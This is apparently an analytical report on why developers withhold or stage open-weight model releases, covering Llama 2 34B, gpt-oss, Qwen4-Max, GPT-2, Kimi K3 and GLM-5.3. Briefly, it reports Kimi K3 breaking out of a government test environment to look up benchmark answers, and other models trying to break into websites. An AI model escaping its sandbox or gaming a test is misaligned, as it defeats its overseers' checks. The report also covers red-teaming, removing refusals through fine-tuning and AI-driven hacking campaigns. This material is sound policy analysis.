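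Other oddities made some readers suspect a fault in the model. Touvron and colleagues report a mathematics score of 24.2 for 34B, below the 28.7 of the much smaller 13B. Meta also trained 34B on GPUs with a lower power limit than those it used for the other sizes, and the run took about 24% more GPU time per parameter than the 70B run. The lower limit may explain some of the extra time. None of this shows that the model was faulty, and Meta's explanation doesn't require a fault. A model that had missed some rounds of red teaming could have a higher violation rate because Meta had corrected fewer of its mistakes.

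Dangerous knowledge would have been a weak reason for withholding 34B, because the published 70B model scored higher in every group of general benchmarks. Publishing 34B would still have helped people with less hardware, because its weights take about 17 GB in 4-bit form and fit on a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory, while those of 70B do not. In its footnote, Meta mentions only the missing tests.

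### Code Llama 34B

The following month, Meta released Code Llama in 7B, 13B and 34B versions. Rozière and colleagues state that each version started from the Llama 2 weights of the same size, so Code Llama 34B is the withheld Llama 2 34B base model trained on a further 500 billion tokens, 85% of them code. Its licence allows research and commercial use.

The further training made the model much better at programming. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, Llama 2 34B solved 22.6% on the first attempt and Code Llama 34B solved 48.8%.

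Meta also released Code Llama - Instruct, a version that follows instructions. The company reused the safety examples from Llama 2-Chat and held three red-teaming exercises with 25 employees, some of them specialists in malicious software. The employees found that the model refused to help with ransomware, which locks a victim's files, but would write a script that encrypted everything in a user's home directory. Such scripts also have legitimate uses. Some of the specialists doubted that the model added much risk, since malicious code is easy to find online.

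Withholding Llama 2 34B thus kept the general chat model and the exact base weights private, but probably not most of what the base model had learned. Training on code can weaken other knowledge, but Meta mixed in some ordinary text to limit that loss. Anyone who wanted a general 34B chat model could fine-tune the Code Llama base model, which had no refusal training to remove.

Meta could still have had a good reason to hold back the chat model. People ask a general chatbot about their health, their relationships and other things they would rarely ask a programming tool, and red teaming with malicious code would not cover those conversations. But the release of Code Llama makes it hard to believe that Meta considered the 34B weights too dangerous to publish. The decision to hold back the chat model is better evidence that Meta had not finished testing a product than that the model was dangerous,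 so it is a poor example of a dangerous model.

### Why one size can fail while its siblings pass

The more models a family has, the more likely it is that at least one will fail a safety test by chance. If a developer tests four sizes, and each has a 5% chance of failing a test it should pass, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. The developer should retest the failed model with new prompts and judge it on the combined results. If it instead repeats the test and keeps the best result, it will clear unsafe models. A model with a real problem and a 20% chance of passing each time has a 49% chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

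Models in the same family are also not always built and trained the same way. The 34B and 70B Llama 2 models used a different kind of attention from the smaller models and were trained at half the learning rate, which controls how strongly each training step changes the weights. For Code Llama, Meta trained the 7B and 13B models, but not the 34B model, to fill in missing code in the middle of a file. When it later adapted the models to long texts, it trained the 34B model for 11,000 steps and the 7B model for 3,000, because some settings had made performance unstable.

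The same training data can affect two sizes of a model differently. Instruction training raised Code Llama 13B's HumanEval score from 36.0% to 42.7% but lowered the 34B model's score from 48.8% to 41.5%. The drop may be partly due to chance, because HumanEval has only 164 problems and the 34B model improved slightly on another programming test. A developer that had measured only the 13B model would have expected the 34B model to improve on HumanEval.

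The ability to answer dangerous questions and the ability to refuse them may also improve at different rates as models get larger. A small model may be harmless because it cannot answer a dangerous question, and a large one because it detects the danger and refuses, even when the user disguises the request. A mid-sized model might be able to answer the question but fail to detect the danger in a disguised request.

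When one model in a family fails an evaluation, the cause determines what the developer should do with the others. If a chat model gives too many harmful answers, the developer can hold back that version, train it further and publish the rest. If a model fails because it has a dangerous capability, the developer should re-examine every larger model, since larger models are usually more capable. If the 34B model can build a working exploit and the 70B model apparently can't, the testers may have failed to bring out the larger model's ability.

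Testing a whole family takes less work than testing the same number of unrelated models, because the testers can reuse their prompts, tools and attack methods. They still have to run the tests on each size. If they don't have time to test every size, the developer can release the ones they have finished testing, as Meta did.

### OpenAI's two delays

On 31 March 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the company would publish an open-weight reasoning model within the year, according to ActuIA's *OpenAI delays launch of its open weight reasoning model again*. OpenAI then planned the release for June. Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* (2025) reports that Altman postponed it because of "something unexpected and quite amazing". BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* later noted that he did not explain what that was.

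In July, about a week before the new launch date, Altman postponed the model again. This time he said OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas", and that he did not know how long this would take. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) also quotes Aidan Clark, who headed research at OpenAI, as saying "This one can't be deprecated", meaning that OpenAI could not retire the model later.

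OpenAI published the model in two sizes on 5 August (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*). The second delay lasted less than four weeks.

OpenAI's July explanation deserves more trust than its June one. Outsiders could not check the June explanation, which sounded more like product development than safety. The July explanation named work that OpenAI could later show, and OpenAI published its study of malicious fine-tuning when it released gpt-oss. Altman had also declined to set a new date before the tests were finished, which put less pressure on the testers. But the public evidence does not show what OpenAI learned during those weeks, or whether it changed the model as a result.

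### Alibaba's Qwen4-Max

*Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that Alibaba had offered its Max models only through its API and chat application since January 2025, while publishing the weights of smaller models. In August 2026 it made an exception and published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. The Decoder's article on the launch (2026) describes it as the first Max model with public weights. Its licence was more restrictive than Qwen3.8-27B's, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*.

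Three months later Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* reports the decision but gives no reason for it. Singh (2026), in *Alibaba says Qwen4-Max cuts task costs by 60%, boosts cyber safeguards*, quotes Alibaba calling it the "most capable model in the Qwen family to date". It has the same total size as its predecessor but activates 71 billion parameters per token instead of 95 billion. Alibaba promised to publish smaller Qwen4 models soon.

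Alibaba said it had removed training data on offensive hacking and kept data on finding and repairing vulnerabilities. ABC Color's *Alibaba presenta su nuevo modelo de IA, Qwen4-Max* (2026) gives, in Spanish, a company statement that its own experts had found substantially better cyberdefence and significantly stronger protection against offensive use. A Vietnamese report, *Alibaba phát hành rộng rãi mô hình AI Qwen4-Max*, adds that internal tests found no evidence that the model would significantly help users with dangerous tasks. If these findings are correct, they are reasons to publish the weights.

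The commercial reasons are easier to find. Jordamøn (2026) reports in *The open-source runway* that in April 2026, before the exception for Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba said it would continue to publish models in "developer-friendly sizes". It kept its most capable models for paying customers and aimed for $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years. Thorbecke notes in *Why China can’t quit ‘open’ AI* that free models bring prestige but do not cover the cost of training and running them. Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model* also describes the split between open and closed sizes as a way to keep control of the flagship while maintaining an open platform.

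A safety reason remains possible. Qwen4-Max ranked first among Chinese models and fifth overall in preliminary results on one public leaderboard. If it were also much better at hacking than any open-weight model, a relative threshold like DeepSeek's would require a strict review before publication. But Alibaba's public statements are evidence against a safety reason, so the commercial explanation is more likely.

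### Muse Spark and Muse Glimmer

After publishing the Llama models, Meta went back to closed models and at first offered Muse Spark without its weights. On 10 August 2026 it published Muse Glimmer, a smaller model with 30 billion parameters. *Meta releases Muse Glimmer AI to challenge closed superintelligence models* (Shah, 2026) describes Glimmer as a compressed model, derived from Muse Spark 1.2, that can run on one consumer graphics card.

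Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company would also publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model* quotes him arguing for "a balance of power favouring people as the foundation for addressing safety risks". He sees wide access as a form of protection because it prevents a few companies from controlling the most advanced AI.

Meta released an open-weight version of Muse Spark on 15 October. It has 816 billion parameters, with 42 billion active at a time, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. So for about two months before that, Meta had offered a small open model alongside a large closed one.

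This looks like staged release by size, but neither Mint nor Shah mentions a safety test that Muse Spark had to pass first. Two months of experience with Glimmer could not have served as that test, since the larger model has 27 times as many parameters and can do more. Shah does mention that an earlier version, Muse Spark 1.1, was accidentally exposed to the internet during testing, which would have been a good reason for extra checks. Without a stated condition for release, outsiders can't tell how much of the wait was for safety, for engineering or for revenue from the closed version.

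### Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta had earlier delayed a large model because of concerns about its performance rather than its safety. In April 2025 it released two Llama 4 models and previewed a much larger one, Behemoth. The following month, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed Behemoth because engineers were struggling to improve it enough, and that some employees doubted it was sufficiently better than earlier models to justify a release.

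Meta had published the smaller models and kept back the largest. A developer would do the same if only the largest had crossed a safety threshold, so without that report, people could easily have mistaken the decision for caution.

An unreleased model, even a strong one, is not by itself evidence of a safety decision, because many models stay private for even more ordinary reasons. Meta fine-tuned a 34B Code Llama model on 15,000 machine-written instructions, and it solved 62.2% of the HumanEval problems. Rozière and colleagues say they made it for comparison and did not release it.

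### Telling safety reasons from commercial ones

Someone judging a decision to withhold weights can check four things:

1. The developer stated a threshold before it had the results. A limit announced afterwards could be one that the company chose to fit a decision it had already made.
2. It published the results that led to the decision, including the version it tested and the number of attempts. It can leave out dangerous details and still report the score and the limit.
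3. It named a condition for release, such as a completed round of red teaming or a successful retest of an altered version.
4. It treated similar models alike. If a company withholds one model because of its hacking ability but publishes another that is just as good at hacking, it needs to explain the difference.

| | Llama 2 34B | gpt-oss, July 2025 | Qwen4-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated beforehand | None reported | Yes, but exact biology limits stayed private | None reported |
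| Published results | Some, with no red-team figures for 34B | Yes, at release | Company summaries only |
| Condition for release | "Sufficient" red teaming, undefined | More safety tests | None reported |
| Similar models treated alike | No, Meta published Code Llama 34B | Both sizes came out together | No, Qwen3.8-Max has public weights |

The case that safety was the reason is strongest for OpenAI's second delay. Meta's explanation for Llama 2 34B is believable, but it was too vague for anyone to check whether the company had done the missing work. Qwen4-Max meets none of the four conditions, and Alibaba did not publicly cite danger as its reason for keeping the model closed.

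A poor result on this test does not prove that a company acted for money. The company may have found something worrying and kept quiet because the details would help attackers or alarm customers. Companies also make many of these decisions for both safety and commercial reasons. A company that earns money from its API loses less by delaying an open-weight release for more tests, so its commercial interest can make it more careful.

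A developer that holds back a model should state which result or missing test caused the decision, what would change it, and when it will review the case. The condition for release is especially useful because people can check it later. If a developer promises to publish the weights once the model passes a retest, but doesn't publish them after it passes, safety no longer explains the decision. If the developer also wants to protect its revenue, it should say so, because otherwise people will have less reason to believe it the next time it withholds a model for safety.

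## Releasing in steps and what can still be done afterwards

A developer that has decided it may publish a model still has to choose how quickly to widen access. Tests show what the model can do when specialists push it, but not what thousands of strangers will ask it for or how long software makers will take to fix the flaws it can find. A release step is useful if it supplies that kind of evidence while the developer can still act on it.

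### Planning the steps

Thinking Machines gives each kind of access its own purpose. Early API access gives defenders time to prepare. Hosted fine-tuning lets vetted defenders build protective tools. The winners of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, built such a tool by fine-tuning a model to find and fix software flaws. Vetted researchers can look inside the model to study how its refusals fail. The public then gets monitored access, so that the company can see patterns of misuse while its controls still apply.

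The company does not treat these steps as a fixed sequence that must end in publication. It admits it has not settled what evidence should justify the next step or what should prevent it, and plans to publish a more detailed framework. The plan below is one way to fill that gap. Its stage lengths and stopping points are suggestions that a developer would have to adapt to the danger it is worried about.

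| Step | What it should reveal | Who watches | How long | What would stop the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API access for selected defenders | Which systems the model can break into, and how fast people can repair them | The defenders and the developer's security staff | Until the most serious flaws have fixes | Serious flaws in widely used software remain open |
| Fine-tuning and internal access for vetted researchers | How much further training adds | Outside evaluators | Until they finish an agreed set of tests | The modified model comes too close to the release threshold |
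| Monitored API access for everyone | What people try to misuse, and how often they succeed | The developer's abuse team, with an outside reviewer | Several weeks, including time to investigate reports | Serious misuse that only monitoring or bans kept in check |
| Weights of a smaller model | What others build from it, and what they remove | The developer, hosting sites and security companies | Several months | Modified copies show an ability that the tests missed |

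Each step also needs enough users to reveal misuse. If one user in 1,000 tries a particular kind of misuse, a group of 50 testers has only about a 5% chance of including such a person. The developer needs about 3,000 users to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Vetting makes such people even rarer, so seeing no misuse among selected partners is weak evidence about how the general public will use the model.

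### GPT-2 in four steps

When OpenAI introduced GPT-2 in February 2019, it withheld the full model because it wrote convincing fake news, and published a version with 8% of the parameters. OpenAI began calling its approach a "staged release" only in May, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model |
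|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% |

With the May release, OpenAI also published samples of text from its larger models and a simple detector, so that others could start work on recognising machine-written text. By August it had given four research groups access to the 774M model and the unreleased full model, under a legal agreement that it published for other organisations to reuse. OpenAI lists their subjects:

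- Cornell University studied how easily the model's disinformation fools people.
- The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism studied how extremists could use the model.
- The University of Oregon looked for bias.
- The University of Texas at Austin tested whether detectors still work after someone has fine-tuned the model.

Researchers at Cornell found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected some of the samples, as a propagandist would, so the figure measures what a human and the model can do together. OpenAI said such results made it more cautious, but it still published the 774M model. It expected to publish the full model within a few months unless a partner's findings or misuse of the 774M model changed its mind, though it did not say how serious the findings or misuse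 would have to be.

OpenAI thought a working detector of model-written text would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%, but the methods it tested reached only the low to mid 90s. Suppose a website receives a million comments, and a model wrote 10,000 of them. A detector that is right 95% of the time about both kinds of text catches 9,500 of the model's comments but also flags 49,500 human-written ones, so only 16% of the comments it flags are model-written. At 99.9% accuracy, about 91% are.

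In November OpenAI published the full model. Cornell had by then asked people to rate the credibility of text from the three larger versions on a scale up to 10:

| Model | Credibility score | Increase over the previous size |
|---|---|---|
| 355M | 6.07 | – |
| 774M | 6.72 | 0.65 |
| 1.5B | 6.91 | 0.19 |

Each model has roughly twice as many parameters as the one before, but the last doubling added less than a third as much credibility as the doubling before it. OpenAI gave this small increase as a reason to release the largest model. This is a sound argument about marginal risk, because anyone who wanted to produce fake articles could already use the 774M model, so withholding the 1.5B version would have made little difference to them.

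But the same figures suggest that the August decision was the important one, because that release brought the larger jump in scores. The scores also cover only one danger. People's opinions of a short text do not measure how much faster a propagandist can work or how well the model responds to further training. The Middlebury researchers tested the effect of further training by fine-tuning GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and showed that it could produce propaganda for each ideology.

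OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse" of GPT-2 after nine months. It had seen some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. It also acknowledged that it could not know about every threat, which matters when people run a model on their own machines.

### Replications, critics and OpenAI's answer

Other groups soon built similar models. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and NVIDIA had trained a GPT-2 model with 8.3 billion parameters. Vanya Cohen, a recent graduate of Brown University, built an open-source replica. By November, other developers had released larger language models, so delaying the last step gave the public little protection. OpenAI's stated reason for finishing its plan was instead to provide a complete example of a staged release.

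OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 influenced other developers for a while. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the large versions of their generator, Grover, and Hugging Face decided not to release a large conversational model. The start-up AI21 Labs published only a 345M version of its generator, which it described as equal in size to the public versions of Grover and GPT-2. In August, OpenAI said that nobody had yet publicly released a model of GPT-2's full size. The voluntary norm had by then held for about six months in a field with few competitors. Many more companies can train strong models today, so the same norm would probably break sooner.

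Some researchers dismissed the affair as a publicity stunt. MIT Technology Review quotes more specific objections. Cohen argued that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because a model like GPT-2 is the best tool for detecting the text it generates. Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, thought the staged release achieved little because the work was so easy to repeat, but that it might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute praised the gradual approach but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

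Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, answered that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that someone had to create them. That is a reasonable defence of the experiment, but it doesn't justify the fear that prompted it. If the main purpose was practice, OpenAI could have said so in February without presenting the model as too dangerous to publish. OpenAI partly met Cohen's objection by giving researchers samples, a detector and access to the full model before it published the weights, though anyone outside those four groups still had to wait for the full model.

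### API first, weights later

Developers now more often stage a release by form of access, with only a short interval between the API and the weights.

| Model (2026) | API available | Promise for the weights | Weights available | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | By 27 July | 27 July | 11 days |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | In about two weeks | 25 August | 11 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October | By 4 November | 4 November | 12 days |

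The Decoder reported the release of K3's weights, and Metro Libre reported the release of K3.1 Pro's. ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* gives 5 November for K3.1 Pro, probably because it was already the next day in Beijing. The date for GLM-5.3 comes from noze's *GLM-5.3*, which describes the release of the weights as three days early.

Moonshot and Z.ai kept their promises, and all three intervals were under two weeks, whereas GPT-2's release took nine months. A short interval can be useful only if somebody has prepared tests in advance.

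K3's release schedule looks like that of a product launch. Moonshot set the date for the weights on the day it introduced the model. It said it needed the time to work with hosting companies and open-source maintainers so that K3 would run reliably on their systems. The British and American government institutes used the interval for a joint test, which they published on 23 July, four days before the weights were released. That was enough time to postpone the release, but hardly enough to retrain the model or repeat a test with more runs. Moonshot had also not said which test results would make it delay the release.

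One problem with K3 became widely known only after anyone could download its weights. Constantin reports that K3 drew scrutiny in August for breaking out of a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Ding and Anderson add that the environment belonged to the UK AI Security Institute and that K3, unlike some American models that summer, did not try to break into other organisations' websites. A longer hosted period would have let Moonshot investigate this behaviour before releasing the weights.

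Moonshot made its main safety decision about K3.1 Pro before the API launch, when it removed cyber-related training data. The following 12 days could have been used to check the result independently. According to benchmark figures reproduced by ITHome, K3.1 Pro scored 74.7 on ExploitBench, the test of building exploits for Chrome. GLM-5.3 had scored 54.4 and K3 32.2. The new score is close to the 76.2% that the leading American models averaged in the government test in July, although the set-ups may differ.

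Moonshot had said it did not want to release a model that was better at hacking than any already freely available. K3.1 Pro's 20-point lead over GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench is hard to reconcile with that aim. However, the table has no ExploitBench score for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which did slightly better than K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's own hacking test, so K3.1 Pro may not have been the strongest open-weight model at hacking. An outside tester could have settled this in a few days.

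Even a short hosted period can produce plenty of data. ITHome reports that K3.1 Pro came first among open-weight models in a public ranking of AI agents, which used signals such as complaints, corrections and failed commands from more than 17,500 real sessions. A developer could check sessions for misuse in a similar way. If 17,500 representative sessions contained no case of a given kind of misuse, its true rate would very likely be below one in 5,800. That would be good evidence about customers but much weaker evidence about attackers, who may wait for the weights because they know the company is watching.

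Z.ai also let people use a model before they knew who had made it. The model, called Ox Alpha, became popular on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. Z.ai later confirmed that it was GLM-5.3 Flash and released its weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes this as a stealth release. Testers in an anonymous trial give honest opinions about quality, but the trial is a poor safety step because a tester who finds something dangerous does not know whom to warn.

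### GLM-5.3 and the warnings before its release

Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights, citing safety. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 but more post-training, and Z.ai wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected". The ExploitBench score had more than doubled from 24.4. On 14 August the company offered the model through its API and coding products, and said it would release the weights after security assessments and work on the safeguards.

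In the meantime, Z.ai screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained it to reject malicious tasks. It reserved the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users, according to The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* describes these users as vetted security partners.

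Z.ai had also worked with Chinese security teams to search open-source software for flaws, and counted 2,436 in 269 projects after experts had reviewed the results. Axios reports that some were in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache projects. Ding and Anderson confirm that Z.ai carried out security reviews and alerted organisations before it published the weights.

These warnings are the most useful part of the release because maintainers can repair the flaws they know about. A general announcement that hacking models are improving would give them nothing to fix. But they had very little time for so much work. At the launch, Z.ai had publicly disclosed only 53 of the flaws, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. It kept the other 2,383 confidential while it notified the projects. To repair those 2,383 before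 25 August, maintainers would have had to fix about 217 a day.

Some of the confidential flaws may have been fixed before the weights came out, but a downloader could use GLM-5.3 to search the same projects for any that remained. Since Z.ai's GLM models had found the flaws, there is a fair chance that a skilled attacker with GLM-5.3 could find some of them again. Z.ai could have reduced that risk by tying the release to the number of serious flaws maintainers had fixed.

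Outsiders also cannot tell what the security assessment found. The model card gives capability scores but no results from the assessment and no limit the model had to meet. The cyber scores are the same as those at launch, so they do not show whether the extra safeguard work changed anything.

Z.ai also could not enforce its restrictions on sensitive functions once people had GLM-5.3's weights, because it could no longer decide who was a trusted user. Delaying the release gave defenders an 11-day head start. DeepLearning.AI's article contrasts these temporary controls with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which still require organisations to register before using the most capable hacking models.

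### Who should get access first

The case for early access is strongest in cybersecurity, because flaws fixed during that period stay fixed after wider release. Thinking Machines compares early access to responsible disclosure, in which someone who finds a flaw tells the software maker privately and allows time for a fix before announcing it. Anthropic followed the same idea with Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of trusted organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview.

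Small groups can easily miss out on early access. Z.ai argued that a few closed-model companies should not control advanced defensive tools, because open-source developers and small security teams need them too. Under its Open Source Shield programme, it promised to audit selected projects and give defenders access to its models. The criticism is fair. A volunteer who maintains a library used by thousands of companies may be a better first recipient than a large bank, because one fix to the library protects everyone who installs the update.

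But every additional recipient is another possible leak. Suppose each organisation with early access has a 0.5% chance of letting an attacker use its account. With ten organisations, the chance that at least one does so is about 5%. With 200, it is about 63%. This risk is more acceptable than that of giving the same number of people the weights, because the developer can close a misused account. However, the attacker keeps any exploits the model has already produced.

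Hosted fine-tuning brings a similar trade-off. Defenders need it to adapt a model to their own systems, but it also lets a dishonest customer train the model to do harm. The worst possible misuse is therefore greater than through an ordinary API, though the company can still monitor the training and revoke access.

A staged release can also be too slow. Thinking Machines warns that the stages must be quick enough that what defenders learn is still relevant. If a rival publishes an equally capable model halfway through a six-month programme, attackers no longer need to wait, and defenders still without access are worse off than if the developer had moved faster. A sensible order is to begin with a few maintainers of critical software, widen access as they finish their repairs, and speed up if comparable weights appear elsewhere.

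### What remains possible after publication

GLM-5.3's page on Hugging Face shows about 410,000 downloads in one month, 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones. Even if many of those downloads came from automated systems, Z.ai could not realistically find every copy. The company can still influence what honest users do, how defenders prepare and what the next model is like.

A licence constrains companies that have something to lose. Metro Libre reports two conditions in K3.1 Pro's licence. A company that offers the model to others as a service and earns more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name. Both conditions are commercial, but Moonshot could also use the separate agreement for safety, by requiring large hosts to run filters,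 report abuse and move customers to a corrected version. These requirements would not affect someone with a private copy, but they could cover a large share of ordinary use.

Guard models are separate classifiers that check requests and answers. OpenAI fine-tuned its gpt-oss weights into gpt-oss-safeguard, which applies a written policy that the user supplies, and any company hosting an open-weight model can run such a classifier alongside it. Publishing a defence also helps attackers somewhat. The detector OpenAI released with the full GPT-2 model recognised about 95% of the model's text, but OpenAI acknowledged that people could use it to learn how to avoid detection. Publishing it was still sensible, because most websites would otherwise have had no detector to study.

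A developer that finds a problem after release can publish an advisory. A useful advisory would name the affected versions, describe the behaviour without showing attackers how to exploit it, and tell hosts and users what to change. The developer should also send it to people who publish popular modified copies, since their versions may have the same problem.

The developer can also change the next version and persuade users to switch by making it better or cheaper. K3.1 Pro costs about a third less than K3 through Moonshot's API and makes fewer factual mistakes in the company's tests, so most customers have reason to switch. People who misuse the old model can keep using it if it suits them better. The new version is also much stronger at hacking, so it improves safety only in comparison with the version Moonshot might have released without removing any data.

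Governments can also intervene in later releases. Ding and Anderson report that in October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce proposed banning the export of AI tools capable of attacking critical national infrastructure. Such a rule could stop a company from publishing its next model abroad, but it could not remove copies of earlier models already there.

### Attacks with a DeepSeek model

In 2019 OpenAI found people discussing misuse but no cases of it. On 29 October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike reported a large hacking campaign that relied mainly on a DeepSeek model. It attributed the campaign to Vapor Panda, a group it links to China. Starting on 17 October, the group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). The targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications companies and American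 defence, nuclear and semiconductor companies.

The hackers ran the model inside ARTEX, a Chinese tool for automated penetration testing. A human operator gave instructions in Chinese, and several AI agents pursued different routes into many networks at once. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said a person typing commands typically issued up to 40 an hour, while ARTEX could allow more than 1,500.

CrowdStrike told the news site CyberScoop that the group had compromised about 140 organisations, but that number is uncertain because it includes cases in which the company had only moderate confidence. In its own report, CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a break-in at nine organisations, which is enough to show serious misuse.

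It is also unclear how much DeepSeek's decision to publish weights contributed to the campaign. The Vanguard USA does not say whether the hackers ran a private copy or used a hosted service. If they used DeepSeek's own API, the company could have detected and banned them, and keeping the weights private would not by itself have prevented the campaign. Amar Ujala's *AI बना साइबर जासूसी का हथियार*, a Hindi article on the same report, says the hackers also used another commercial model. The campaign does not show what they could have achieved with other tools.

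In August the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 said that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI, according to The Straits Times' *China’s hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say*. TeamT5's researchers could not always tell which model was used, but they found that DeepSeek was popular because it was cheap, easy to customise and weakly safeguarded. They had recorded no incidents involving Kimi K3, which they believed was too expensive for hackers to run.

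Cost matters to attackers because their agents read so much text. In a single intrusion by Vapor Panda, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. At K3.1 Pro's API price of $2 per million input tokens, that would cost $2,800, and 200 intrusions of that size would cost $560,000. A government could pay that, but a cheaper model would let it attack more targets for the same money. So developers should not assume that attackers will always choose the most capable model available.

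TeamT5's findings also suggest that refusals have practical value even though they are easy to remove. Its chief analyst, Charles Li, said that hackers wanted Western models but found their safeguards much harder to get past. Those safeguards include server-side controls as well as refusals, so refusals alone may not explain the difference. Still, some attackers evidently prefer a model that needs no modification. Attackers also tried to use closed models. The Straits Times describes a seller of hacking tools that asked ChatGPT to help decrypt an employee's messages, stolen from a Western think tank.

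Security advisories such as CrowdStrike's can still help after the weights are public. According to National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*, CrowdStrike's main recommendations are to replace keys and passwords that may have leaked, update machines connected to the internet, install software that detects intrusions as they happen, and search for traces of ARTEX, such as commands containing "artx". Most of this advice works whichever model the attackers use, but searching for ARTEX traces will help only until they rename the tool.

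## Judging a developer's release decision from outside

People outside a company usually have to rely on documents to judge its decision to release a model. A hospital, a regulator or a journalist can download the weights and test them, but only after the developer has made that decision. To judge it, they need to know what the developer had found out by the day it released the weights.

### Seven questions to ask in order

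1. Did the developer publish a release threshold before it had the results? Look for a dated document that says which result would have stopped the release.
2. Is the model in the safety report the one on the download page? Compare the names, sizes and dates. Results for a hosted version with filters do not count as results for the weights.
3. Did the testers remove the safeguards? A refusal rate alone does not answer this question.
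4. Did the developer test each size? If it tested only the largest, check whether the others had the same data and post-training.
5. Who checked the work, and what did they see? A reviewer may have read the plan but not the results, or may have had only a few days.
6. What did the developer disclose? A useful report gives scores, the number of attempts, the tools the model had and the models it was compared with.
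7. Who could say no? Look for a named person or committee that does not answer to the team launching the product.

A bad answer near the top of the list makes the answers below it count for less. For example, if the developer published a different version from the one it tested, a detailed report and a respected reviewer add little reassurance.

Developers have often answered the third question badly. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, by the safety organisation FAR.AI, argues that companies should report results both with and without safeguards. It found that Google's Gemini 1.5 card gave only results with safeguards, and that Anthropic gave only results without them for Claude 3 and 3.5. Meta claimed to have tested whether the open-weight Llama 3.1 could help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but reported only that it had not detected "a meaningful uplift". An outsider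 cannot tell from this what Meta tested or how large an uplift it would have detected.

A missing answer matters little if the model is much less capable than those already available to download, but it may be reason enough to object to the release of a model that would be the most capable open-weight model in hacking or biology.

### gpt-oss and DeepSeek V3.2 side by side

OpenAI's gpt-oss is one of the best-documented open-weight releases, and DeepSeek's V3.2, published four months later, is one of the worst-documented from a leading company.

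| Question | gpt-oss (August 2025) | DeepSeek V3.2 (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold published beforehand | Partly: the High level was public, the exact biology limits were not | No |
| Tested model the same as the published one | Nearly: a late copy of the larger model | No test reported |
| Safeguards removed | Yes, and OpenAI trained the model further for harmful tasks | No test reported |
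| Each size tested | Malicious fine-tuning on the larger size only | No test reported |
| Outside check | METR and others reviewed the method but not the final results | None reported |
| Disclosure | Method, scores and comparison models | Capability results but no safety results |
| Who could say no | OpenAI itself; METR did not judge whether to release | Not stated |

Even for gpt-oss, the answer to only one question is clearly yes. The most serious gap is that the biology limits are private. Testing a nearly finished copy is a small gap, because the last changes to a model rarely add much dangerous knowledge. Leaving the smaller model out of the fine-tuning study is also defensible, since the larger one stayed below the High level.

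For V3.2, most of the table is empty. Transformer pointed out that DeepSeek might have run tests without publishing them, and some evidence supports that possibility. According to Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, DeepSeek's earlier technical papers included a figure showing that jailbreaks worked up to three times as often on its model as on comparable ones, so DeepSeek had tested at least one model and published an unflattering result. In its public explanation of how its models work, DeepSeek also says it carries out safety evaluations and attack tests, the news site Arab48 reports. But a reader can't tell from such a general statement whether anyone tested V3.2.

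It is reasonable to conclude that DeepSeek gave outsiders no grounds for confidence in V3.2, although the model was probably not dangerous. For a later model, outsiders could answer the first and last questions from DeepSeek's December 2026 release policy, which sets conditions and names a committee that must approve riskier releases.

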